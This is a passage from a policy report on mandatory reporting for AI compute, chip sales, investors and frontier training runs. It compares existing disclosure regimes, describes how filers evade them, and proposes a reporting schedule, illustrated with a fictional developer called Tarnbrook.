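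The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on clusters would have allowed something similar. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. This test is much stricter than the registries', although a cloud company in Malaysia is less able than a government to trace an owner through several shell companies.

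Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so the rule creates new records on American data centres there. It is too early to say how many sellers comply. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The department is taking comments until January 19.

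The rule controls chips that leave the United States, so it does not appear to affect a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in June, would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse to the department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". But reporting would be voluntary, and a cloud company might be reluctant to report a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars.

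### What buyers declare, and where the chips go

Smuggling cases are the best evidence of how far sellers can trust what buyers tell them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the machines, in transactions worth about $390 million. That November, US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a Florida company that called itself a realtor but had never handled a property sale. In December, US prosecutors announced a Texas case involving at least $160 million of chips. Members of the smuggling network allegedly bought through intermediaries, named false customers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

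A larger case followed in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited NBC. Prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers for inspectors to look at.

These cases show that a buyer can satisfy a seller's paperwork for a very large order while lying about the user. They are not enough to estimate what share of declarations are false, since they include only people who were caught, and some of the charges have not reached trial. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the smuggling as large-scale and says it undermines the export controls.

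Sellers have their own reasons not to examine their buyers too closely. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The department faced criticism while preparing the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The Information has also reported that Jensen Huang's long-standing ties to businesswoman Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

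The Chip Security Act would rely less on declarations. It would require a way to check whether chips sold abroad had been moved to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as options.

The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 thousandths of a second, the signal's round trip cannot have exceeded 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a signal even from a nearby chip. The method also cannot show who is using the chip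 or what for, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting it remotely.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

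The bill may allow the weakest method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March accepts "periodic" audits, and objects that a buyer with advance notice could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the alleged dummy servers suggest the concern is practical. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Congress is considering adding the act to the annual defence bill, whose final text is due this month.

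### Energy reports from data centres

The EU already collects reports from data centres for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues describe how operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report figures that include power capacity, energy use, data traffic and waste heat. The rule covers quite small sites, because roughly 400 H100 chips are enough to reach 500 kilowatts, at up to about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. The United States does not appear to have an equivalent federal register.

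Power capacity limits how many chips a site can hold. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 64 megawatts for the servers alone, so a site with a reported capacity of 20 megawatts could not be running them all. Reported capacity would be a useful check on a company that owned its data centre and had no cloud provider. But the EU's reports are annual and do not identify customers, and a year's electricity total is not enough to determine whether a 58-day training run took place.

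### Staying out of the sellers' records

A developer could avoid being reported by splitting work between cloud companies, much as people split cash transactions to stay under a bank's reporting threshold, which is called structuring. If a developer rented 10,000 chips for 90 days from each of five companies, no single company would supply enough ordinary computing for a run of 10^26 operations, but the five together would. When one run is split, the chips must keep exchanging data over slower links, so it is easier to divide a project into stages and run each at a different company.

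Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to spot such customers, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. An authority that received every company's report could add up the totals if the reports all identified customers in the same way.

That addition fails if a developer uses a shell company that nobody connects to it. Resale has a similar effect, because the original seller knows only the first buyer. Sellers could require resellers to name the final user, as the 2024 proposal would have done for foreign customers, but the smuggling cases suggest that such names may be unreliable.

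A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report on it. Heim and colleagues would treat the developer's internal computing division as a provider with the same duties, so it would at least have to keep records, but those records would come from the developer itself. Independent evidence would come from the chip maker's sales, the electricity supply and any lender's claim on the equipment.

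*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that chips automatically log large jobs and send a summary to an overseer. This would work no matter who owned the building, but it would require new hardware features and a level of trust in the overseer that few governments or companies are likely to have now.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

The basic cross-check needs only the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use, all of which the cloud company already holds. Customers may still object to a cloud company reporting on them, and an authority would have to keep this information from the developer's rivals. A developer's code and data are valuable secrets, and Egan and Heim expect a strong reaction from industry to any rule that exposes them. Monitoring how a customer uses the chips is more intrusive than the basic cross-check,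 and Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for lower-risk work.

Customer checks can be expensive, as they are in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check millions of ordinary customers, while a high computing threshold would cover perhaps a few dozen, each spending tens of millions of dollars or more. The cost would grow quickly if lawmakers set the threshold as low as the 760 chips in the November rule.

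The fear of losing business to foreign cloud companies is harder to dismiss. Customers that don't want to answer questions can rent elsewhere, and Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access partly for this reason. They argued that rented computing gives the United States more control than exported chips, because the provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access. Foreign competitors mostly depend on American chips, so the US government can use export rules to impose similar duties on them, as it began to do in November. It lacks that leverage over data centres that run on Chinese chips, and its leverage will weaken as those chips improve.

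## The cases compared on compliance, gaming and usefulness

The first table sets out how eleven reporting regimes work, and the second sets out what is publicly known about their results.

| Regime | Filer | Trigger | Recipient | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form PF | Registered private fund advisers | $150 million in private funds | SEC, in confidence | SEC examinations | Fines, occasionally used |
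| British ownership register | Nearly all companies | Being a registered company | Companies House, public | Identity checks | Fines, first used for identity checks in 2026 |
| EU ownership registries | Companies and many trusts | Being a company or trust of a covered kind | National registrars, restricted access | Registrars; banks report discrepancies | Varies by country |
| US ownership registry | Most small companies until 2025, now some foreign ones | Formation or registration in a state | FinCEN, in confidence | None as a matter of routine | Fines and prison; no use known |
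| ClinicalTrials.gov | Trial sponsors | First patient enrolled | Registry, public | Registry staff review results | Daily fines, apparently never used |
| Outbound investment rule | American investors | Chinese model above 10^23 operations, or certain uses | Treasury, in confidence | Treasury inquiries | Up to twice the deal's value; none announced |
| New York register | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | DIGIT, partly public | No outside audit | $1,000 a day or more, from 2027 |
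| Stock market listing | Companies selling shares to the public | The sale | SEC, public | Auditors and SEC staff | Blocked sale, fines, lawsuits |
| US training-run survey of 2024 | Developers that Commerce identified | Run above 10^26 operations | Commerce, in confidence | None known | Fine or prison; no use known |
| EU training notice | Model developers | 10^25 operations | European Commission, in confidence | Commission can demand documents | 3% of turnover or €15 million; no use known |
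| US chip export controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Restricted buyer, country or remote user | Commerce, in confidence | Some inspections | Refused licence, prosecution |

"None known" means there is no known public evidence, though the authority may hold unpublished evidence. "Possible" means the rules allow the gaming but nobody has documented it.

| Regime | Measured compliance | Main form of gaming | Documented use |
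|---|---|---|---|
| Form PF | None known | Timing assets around the test date (possible) | Research on hedge funds in March 2020; examinations |
| British ownership register | About 90% of companies, on identity checks | False names; owners behind foreign entities | Police inquiries; 19 Insolvency Service investigations |
| EU ownership registries | None known | Stakes below 25% (possible) | Journalists' OpenLux investigation |
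| US ownership registry | No fair rate | None known | Searches by six agencies, with no published results |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | 88.4% of registrations and 39.5% of results on time | Vague or switched outcomes | Outsiders found missing and altered results |
| Outbound investment rule | None known | Loans and relocated companies (possible) | None known |
| New York register | Too early | Growing large without revenue (possible) | Too early |
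| Stock market listing | None known | Staying private; very general risk warnings | Corrected estimates of Anthropic's commitments |
| US training-run survey of 2024 | None known | None known | None known |
| EU training notice | None known | Distillation (possible) | None known |
| US chip export controls | None known | False end users | Prosecutions, though it is unclear whether filings prompted them |

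### What goes with high compliance

Only the British register and ClinicalTrials.gov have a usable compliance rate, so comparing regimes proves little. Comparing different duties or filers within one regime is more informative, because the law and the regulator stay the same.

Compliance seems to be higher when filers are few and well known, but having a complete list of them probably matters more. In the trial registry, sponsors with at least 988 trials had confirmed 91.7% of their entries within the past year, compared with 61.6% for sponsors with 11 or fewer. DeVito and Goldacre found that the large sponsors' odds of complying were still almost nine times as high after adjusting for the type of sponsor and trial. Yet about 90% of the roughly 5.5 million companies on the British register also comply. Companies House has a complete list of them because a British company does not legally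 exist until it is registered. For the outbound rule, the Treasury has no list of deals, even though few Americans invest in Chinese AI. Regulators could easily list the large AI developers, but not the SPVs that invest in them.

It also helps if an outside party can refuse something the filer wants. Nearly all the trial results that passed the registry staff's review had the required protocol and analysis plan, but only 3.1% of the 3,414 overdue trials with no results submitted had any of these documents. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the review, because a sponsor that neglects its results will usually neglect these documents too.

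The power to refuse is not enough to ensure compliance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who do not report. Yet a 2022 government audit concluded that NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. NIH has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about possible violations. Refusal probably works best as a routine step before the filer gets what it wants. A journal editor asks every author for a registration number before publishing, whereas NIH has to single out a researcher who already has the money.

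The evidence for publicly listing late filers is weaker. Many British universities cleared their backlogs of trial results after a tracker exposed them, but a parliamentary committee had also written to them. The US FDA began posting its warning letters in December 2023, which FDA (2024) said might increase voluntary compliance. Yet in 2026 the FDA counted almost as large a share of results missing as the Oxford data had shown in 2021, though the two counts use different methods. A public list probably works only if someone with some power over the filers, such as a funder or a lender, reads it.

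Penalties can have a large effect, and the fine on the Bank of Boston led other banks to report. But sponsors register most clinical trials on time even though the FDA has apparently never fined anyone. By December 2023 it had sent five formal notices of noncompliance, and all five cases had ended without a fine. Sponsors may care more about whether anyone will notice noncompliance. British compliance also rose while the only known fines for missed identity checks were a few hundred pounds at most.

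Large fines can also be hard to impose. The FDA can seek more than $14,000 a day for each clinical trial, but it must first gather evidence and choose witnesses. The sponsor can then demand a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal to a departmental board, then to a federal court. A small, automatic late fee might be a more credible threat.

### Four kinds of gaming

A filer can stay below a trigger by dividing a stake among SPVs or a training project among several runs. Private fund advisers bunch just below the size at which they must register with the SEC, which suggests that some avoid crossing it. Regulators usually respond by adding together everything under common control. Measuring over a period instead of on one day, as Form PF does for hedge funds, also helps. Regulators also need a way to reach important filers that remain below the trigger, as the European Commission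 can by designating a model.

Adding deals together does not help when a filer switches to an exempt type of deal or moves to an exempt place, as when an American lends to a Chinese developer instead of buying its shares. Lawmakers can base the duty to report on what a deal achieves, for instance by covering any financing that pays for a large amount of computing. Broad definitions also cover many harmless deals, so it may be cheaper to get a report from someone who cannot move as easily, such as the owner of the data centre.

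A developer can comply with the rule by filing a vague report, such as a notice that a model exceeded 10^23 operations, but readers learn very little from it. Forms should therefore require numbers, units and dates, and staff or software should reject incomplete answers. Too much detail can be just as unhelpful, for example if a developer lists thousands of training data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

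False reports are the hardest to detect because they can look complete. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a study by Jones and colleagues in which researchers had left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Better forms would not have prevented this, so an authority needs a second record from someone with different interests, such as a cloud company's bill to compare with a developer's compute total. Surprise inspections help where no such record exists, but inspectors should probably test the machines as well as count them, given the alleged smugglers' dummy servers.

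### Confidential and public reports

Confidential reports can contain details that would harm the filer if they were public, such as how soon a hedge fund's lenders can demand repayment. Medicine uses both confidential and public reports. The FDA says the public results are only a small part of what a company submits when it seeks approval, and are generally not enough on their own to judge a product's safety or effectiveness.

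The risk of a leak still limits what filers will accept. Fund managers objected to the 2024 changes to Form PF partly because they worried about the security of information about their strategies, according to *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance to July 1* (2026).

Public reports let outsiders find errors that the authority has missed or has no time to pursue. By October 2023 the FDA had done more than 430 inspections that covered the registry rules, and it reported high compliance. Researchers in Oxford, using only public data, had found more than 5,000 trials with late or missing results. The outsiders' count has limits, though. The FDA says no software can reliably identify the trials that the law covers, because its staff have to check confidential documents to do so.

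The public may not even know whether officials use a confidential registry. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) gives a rare account of such use, by six law enforcement agencies with access to the US ownership registry in a pilot programme. Their searches rose from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN attributes the decline to lawsuits and rule changes, but the court orders it cites came in December and January, so they cannot explain the drop in October. The public has these figures because Congress required GAO to audit access to the registry every year for seven years. Other confidential regimes could have the same kind of audit.

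An authority can also publish part of a report. New York will publish the names of developers that have filed, even if it decides not to publish their owners' names. Publishing names and filing dates would let outsiders look for developers that haven't filed, but not check whether the answers in a report are true.

### Why more information may not improve oversight

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require developers to describe their training data. Each is a gap between what lawmakers hope disclosure will achieve and what it does achieve.

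The specification gap arises when the required information does not answer the question lawmakers had in mind. California's AB 2013 makes developers say whether their training data include personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own data would need a way to search the data, which no current policy requires. Form PF has the same problem with AI, because officials cannot pick out AI investments from its industry totals.

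Weak enforcement can let companies disclose less than the law requires. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under California's general law on unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so saying nothing could be cheaper. Rules for food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, have also been hard to enforce. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up random testing.

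The impact gap is that even accurate information may change nothing, or change the wrong thing. After US law required food companies to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. AI developers could similarly send notices about many trivial training runs, making notices about important runs harder to find.

The paper relies mainly on legal analysis and examples from other fields, so it gives good reasons for doubt but does not measure how often disclosure fails. The impact gap it describes also depends partly on consumers, who may not understand a disclosure or may have no better product to choose. A regulator with the staff to read a report and the power to act on it does not need consumers to react.

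The Fed's count of AI commitments avoided the first two gaps. Fed staff had a definite question, accounting rules defined most of the figures they needed, and auditors had checked the companies' accounts. The count's impact is still uncertain, since the known result so far is more analysis. By contrast, there is no public sign that anyone used the answers to the 2024 US training-run survey.

### Why several regimes shrank in 2025 and 2026

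Most of the American cutbacks followed the change of administration in January 2025. The new officials gave more weight to the cost of filing, which companies can state in dollars. The benefits were harder to defend because several of the regimes had barely started.

Uncertainty about the ownership registry and low use of it probably reinforced each other. FinCEN exempted American companies through an interim rule in March 2025. Two of the six pilot agencies ended their access that summer, and the FBI's agreement lapsed in February 2026. FinCEN was processing requests from 22 more agencies but largely paused that work while it prepared the final rule. By the end of March, only one of those requests had led to a completed agreement, with the Treasury office that reviews investments for security risks. In May, GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) pointed out that the Treasury's own risk assessment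 that year described shell companies used to launder money from drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to deal with the risks of the exemption, but the Treasury disagreed. In August FinCEN made the exemption permanent, saying that the domestic reports were not highly useful.

Other changes had different causes. The EU closed its ownership registries to the general public because of a court ruling on privacy, and the Treasury wants to drop its compute limits because AI has advanced quickly. Britain and New York added requirements over the same period, and the EU began to enforce its rules on AI models, so there was no general retreat from reporting.

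An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to remove, because a president can revoke it with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's order on training runs on his first day back in office. He kept Biden's order on Chinese investments because his administration also wanted to restrict them, and Congress later put the programme into law.

An agency normally has to propose a change to its rules, take comments and give reasons that could hold up in court. Postponing a rule is much easier, and after four delays, no adviser has yet had to follow the February 2024 amendments to Form PF. The agencies can also change who files, because they set the $150 million threshold. The IAA, a trade association for investment advisers, supports raising it to $1 billion, which would exempt about 43% of current filers.

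A statute is harder to repeal but may let an agency remove most of its effect. The Corporate Transparency Act became law after Congress overrode Trump's veto, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts. The Act was part of a large defence bill, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the registry itself. It lets the Treasury exempt further classes of company if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. The Treasury used that power to exempt more than 99% of the entities that had been required to report.

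Lawmakers can protect a rule by stating in the statute who must file and at what thresholds, as New York did with its 5% ownership line, and by limiting the power to grant exemptions. But fixed numbers go out of date, especially for computing, so a statute could fix the duty to report and let an agency adjust the compute threshold within set limits. It could also require the agency to keep past reports for a number of years, because a later government that restores the rule could not recover records its predecessor had deleted.

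## What investors, compute sellers and developers could be required to report

A reporting schedule for AI could require three items from investors and lenders, three from compute sellers and four from developers. In the tables, "in force" means a law or official code somewhere already requires a similar report. "Proposed" means only a bill, draft rule or paper contains the item, and "new" means no law or published proposal appears to contain it in this form.

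Most of the triggers depend on two definitions. An advanced chip is one as fast as an Nvidia H100, and a faster chip counts as more than one advanced chip. A covered company is a developer that has raised at least $1 billion or plans a project above 10^26 operations, or any entity that owns at least 3,000 advanced chips. The Commerce Department would publish a list of covered companies so investors could check whether a deal counts.

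Running at full speed for a year, 3,000 advanced chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations. At a realistic 40% of top speed, they would perform about 7.6 × 10^25, even with faster 8-bit arithmetic. A developer with fewer than 3,000 chips is therefore very unlikely to complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year.

### Investors and lenders

These reports would go in confidence to the Office of Financial Research (OFR) in the Treasury, which would publish totals every quarter.

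| Report | Purpose | Trigger | Deadline | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exposures: amount, terms, collateral, guarantees | Show who loses if AI companies fail | $100 million in one covered company, with affiliates added together | 30 days after each quarter | The company's share register and loan records | Proposed |
| Ultimate source of funds | Find foreign states and hidden backers | Anyone who supplies $50 million or more of such an investment | 30 days after the deal | Records of the bank that moved the money | New |
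| Rights: board seats, vetoes, access to models, plans or buildings | Find influence that a small stake can hide | Any such right, whatever the stake | 30 days after the deal | The signed agreement, which the developer also files | In force for Americans investing in Chinese AI; new for investors in American AI |

The exposure report takes most of its content from the AI Bubble Transparency Act, but investors would file every quarter instead of once and would name the companies whose shares they hold. Industrial companies would also have to file, so Broadcom would have to report its promise to cover interest on Anthropic's chip notes.

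To report the source of its funds, an investor would trace the money back until it reached a person, a government, a listed company or a regulated pension fund, and could ignore anyone who supplied less than $50 million. A dollar threshold suits AI better than the registries' 25% threshold, because a 25% stake in a large developer can be worth more than $100 billion.

Many SPV organisers and foreign funds have no American regulator, so fines alone might not reach them. The rules could require covered companies to refuse private money from anyone without a filing number. This check would not work for freely traded bonds, because their holders can change without the borrower's consent.

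### Compute sellers

Compute sellers would report in confidence to the Commerce Department.

| Report | Purpose | Trigger | Deadline | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales: buyer, type, number, delivery address | Give early warning of large clusters and detect diversion | 3,000 advanced chips to one buyer in 12 months | 30 days after each quarter | Cluster reports and inspections | In force for exports that need a licence; new for domestic sales |
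| Clusters: owner, location, chips, power capacity | Show where large runs can take place | 3,000 linked advanced chips | 30 days before opening, and 30 days after a change | Chip sales, electricity connections, inspections | Proposed |
| Leases and customers: customer, chip-hours, long steady jobs | Provide a second record of training | 26 million chip-hours for one customer in 12 months | 30 days after each quarter | The customer's own reports and audits of bills | Proposed |

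The legal threshold of 26 million chip-hours is equivalent to about 3,000 chips running continuously for a year. Egan and Heim suggested that sellers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A seller could then tell a customer in advance that a report was coming.

The cluster report has a precedent in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have required owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second to report each site's location and owner. Mitt Romney introduced the bill with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent, but it lapsed without a vote. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal used the same computing threshold, which would leave out a site with 50,000 advanced chips, even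 though such a site could train a frontier model in two months.

Inspections would matter most where a developer owns its chips, because there is no compute seller whose records could be checked against the developer's reports. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests both routine inspections and "challenge" inspections, which an authority carries out when it suspects a violation.

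### Developers

Developers would also report to the Commerce Department. The department would keep the contents confidential but publish each developer's name and filing dates after the quarter ends, so outsiders could look for missing reports.

| Report | Purpose | Trigger | Deadline | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run: operations, dates, cluster, safety tests, scores that would stop the run | Let officials ask questions before the developer spends most of the money | Project above 10^26 operations, counting all stages and discarded versions | 30 days before the start | Sellers' leases | Compute estimate in force in the EU; test plan new |
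| Changes of plan | Reveal tests that a developer drops or weakens | Compute up by a quarter, a different cluster, or any change to a test | 14 days after the change | Archive of every version | New |
| Completed run: operations by activity, dates, test results | Compare the plan with what happened | Every registered run, including abandoned ones | 30 days after the end, or before release if earlier | Sellers' chip-hours and an outside auditor | Model reports in force under an EU code; itemised compute proposed |
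| Owners | Give officials a list to compare with investors' reports | Holders of 1% or $100 million in any covered developer | Within 30 days of joining the list, then yearly and after changes | Investors' reports | In force in New York from January 2027, with higher thresholds |

Casper and colleagues propose that developers show both the calculation and the final count for each activity in a completed run, such as preparing data, the main training and fine-tuning. An auditor could then see which part of a suspicious total to question.

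According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models must already give the AI Office a report on a model's design, abilities and training by the time they put it on the market. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This schedule would also apply to models that developers use only internally.

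Congress could let the Commerce Department set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let officials raise the threshold but never lower it, which could be a mistake as training methods improve.

Developers that filed late would owe $10,000 a day, the penalty the same bill sets for its ownership register. The stronger sanction would be to bar sellers from starting a job above the trigger until the developer gave them the run's registration number.

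### Tarnbrook, a developer with no revenue

Suppose Tarnbrook, a fictional Californian developer that sells nothing, raises $4 billion in March 2027 at a valuation of $40 billion. A venture fund pays $2 billion for 5% and gets a board seat. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) with 200 investors pays $1 billion for 2.5%. A foreign state fund also pays $1 billion for 2.5%, and gets the right to try models before release. Tarnbrook does not know that the state fund also owns a Cayman company that put $400 million into the SPV.

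Tarnbrook leases 50,000 advanced chips from an entity that owns a single data centre in Texas and has borrowed $2 billion from credit funds and insurers. Training starts on June 1 and ends on September 25, because a run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes 116 days at about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. In August Tarnbrook cuts a planned biology test from 100 attempts per question to ten. It will use the model for its own research and may sell it in Europe in 2028.

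| Fact | Who would learn it under the law of December 2026 | Who would learn it under the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The $4 billion sale | The SEC, as a total and a number of investors, if Tarnbrook uses Regulation D | The Treasury, with each large investor's name and terms |
| The venture fund's board seat | Probably the antitrust agencies, from a merger filing | The Treasury |
| The state fund's direct stake and its access to models | The Treasury, if the fund notifies it or officials find the deal | The Treasury, within 30 days |
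| The state fund's money in the SPV | Probably nobody | The Treasury, within 30 days |
| The data centre's loans | Several supervisors, each of which sees a part | The Treasury, for lenders with $100 million or more |
| The 50,000 chips | No US authority, unless it asks | Commerce, before the site opens |
| The training run | The European Commission, if Tarnbrook intends to sell the model in the EU | Commerce, by May 2 |
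| The weaker biology test | Nobody | Commerce, within two weeks |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, may be able to review the state fund's stake because the fund gets to see unreleased technology. The fund has to notify the committee in advance only in limited cases, mainly if the technology would need an export licence for the fund's country or if a state-backed buyer takes at least 25% of the votes.

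State AI laws would add little. Under the definitions in California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, Tarnbrook would have to report serious safety incidents from the start of training. New York would require the same. But because Tarnbrook has no revenue, it would not have to name its owners in New York's register.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the same gap. Its ownership register would cover only developers that have both spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue, so Tarnbrook could spend all $4 billion without registering. Tarnbrook would, however, face penalties for hiding a safety incident, which it would not under New York's law.

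Any notice to the European Commission would contain little more than the number of operations. The schedule would change this only if the EU adopted it or the US government shared the reports.

#### What would still escape

A state could try to hide its $400 million investment in the SPV by routing it through nine unconnected companies, each supplying less than $50 million. Only a false answer about who was behind the companies would break the rule, and an examiner would find it hard to prove that the answer was false. The reports would also leave out influence that does not depend on a contract, such as a hint from the state that it would become Tarnbrook's first large customer.

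Tarnbrook could avoid being reported by its compute sellers by renting fewer than 26 million chip-hours from each of six companies. It would still have to register the run, but if it lied, nobody would have a record that contradicted it. A developer with much better methods could build an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, without filing anything about the run. Even from complete and honest reports, officials would not learn of a dangerous ability that Tarnbrook had not tested for.

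### Matching the three sets of reports

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no single cloud company's records cover all of a developer's computing. A central authority would therefore have to match the reports, which would require every filer to use the same identifiers.

Companies, funds and SPVs could identify themselves with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis, during which they struggled to add up exposures to the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group. Since 2018, European investment firms have had to obtain the code from corporate clients before trading for them. The records for each code list the company's parent for accounting purposes but not the people who own it, so investors would still have to report the source of their funds.

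The Commerce Department would give each cluster a number when its owner registered it, and each training project a number when the developer filed its plan. The project would keep its number through later stages. The seller would put both numbers in its quarterly report.

In Tarnbrook's case, the data centre would report

50,000 chips × 24 hours × 116 days ≈ 139 million chip-hours.

At full speed, those chip-hours could have produced 5.0 × 10^26 operations. Tarnbrook's figure of 2.0 × 10^26 implies that the chips ran at 40% of full speed, which is normal. If Tarnbrook had reported 9 × 10^25, just below the trigger, the implied speed would have been 18%, and software could have flagged that as unusually low. The low speed might have an innocent explanation, such as time spent serving users or restarting a failed run, so an official would have to ask.

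The same method works for tracing investment. The Treasury would find the state fund's identifier twice, once as a direct investor and once behind the SPV, and add the stakes. They total $1.4 billion, or 3.5% of Tarnbrook.

Future chips may make the compute figures easier to trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would sign a record of how much computing they did in a training run, so that neither the developer nor the seller could easily alter it.

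#### Who would hold the reports

Dividing the reports between the Treasury and Commerce makes better use of what each already does, though a single agency could match the reports more easily. The Treasury reviews foreign investments, and its research office can subpoena financial companies. Commerce licenses chip exports, and in 2024 it surveyed developers about their training runs. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a new under secretary for AI security, who could oversee Commerce's half of the reports.

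The Commerce Department would send the Treasury the names of covered companies and their landlords. The Treasury would send back information on owners, stakes and special rights, but not on interest rates or collateral. In the EU, the AI Office could hold the reports on training runs, and financial regulators could hold the reports on financing.

### Cost, theft and trade secrets

Few small firms would have to file. Commerce's 2024 proposal implied about 333 hours of work a year for each developer, which a company planning to spend $170 million on one training run can manage. The burden would be greater for SPV organisers, although they already collect their investors' names and tax details. Some small fund advisers would stop filing Form PF under the SEC's proposal but would have to report an AI stake instead.

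Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a draft federal statute that differing state rules burden start-ups and open-source developers in particular. Congress could replace those rules with one federal form. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But the bill's ownership register would not open until a year after enactment, so Congress should keep the state rules in force until federal filing begins.

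Theft is a more serious worry. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on unpublished company results. In December 2024 Chinese state-backed hackers got into Treasury computers, and their targets reportedly included the office that reviews foreign investments. Anyone who stole the full set of AI reports would know where the largest clusters were and which models had failed a safety test.

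Commerce recognised the problem in 2024, when it asked for comments on how to collect and store developers' data, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024). The most reliable protection is to collect less. The schedule does not require code, training data or model parameters, and developers could report test scores without the questions or the model's answers. Splitting the reports between two departments would prevent one break-in from exposing them all. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict incident and risk reports to staff who need to see them.

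Forcing developers to disclose trade secrets raises constitutional as well as commercial concerns. The AI developer xAI is suing to block AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without compensation (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

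A confidential report carries much less of this risk. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. It also held that a company had no such claim if it knew when it submitted the data that the government might publish them. Congress should therefore specify from the beginning which facts will become public and when. The FRONTIER Act offers a sensible compromise for the public part by letting a developer redact secrets if it justifies the redaction and sends officials the full text.

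### The limits on compelled speech

US courts treat an order to disclose information as a regulation of speech, so a developer could challenge much of the schedule under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests a court might apply.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
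| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
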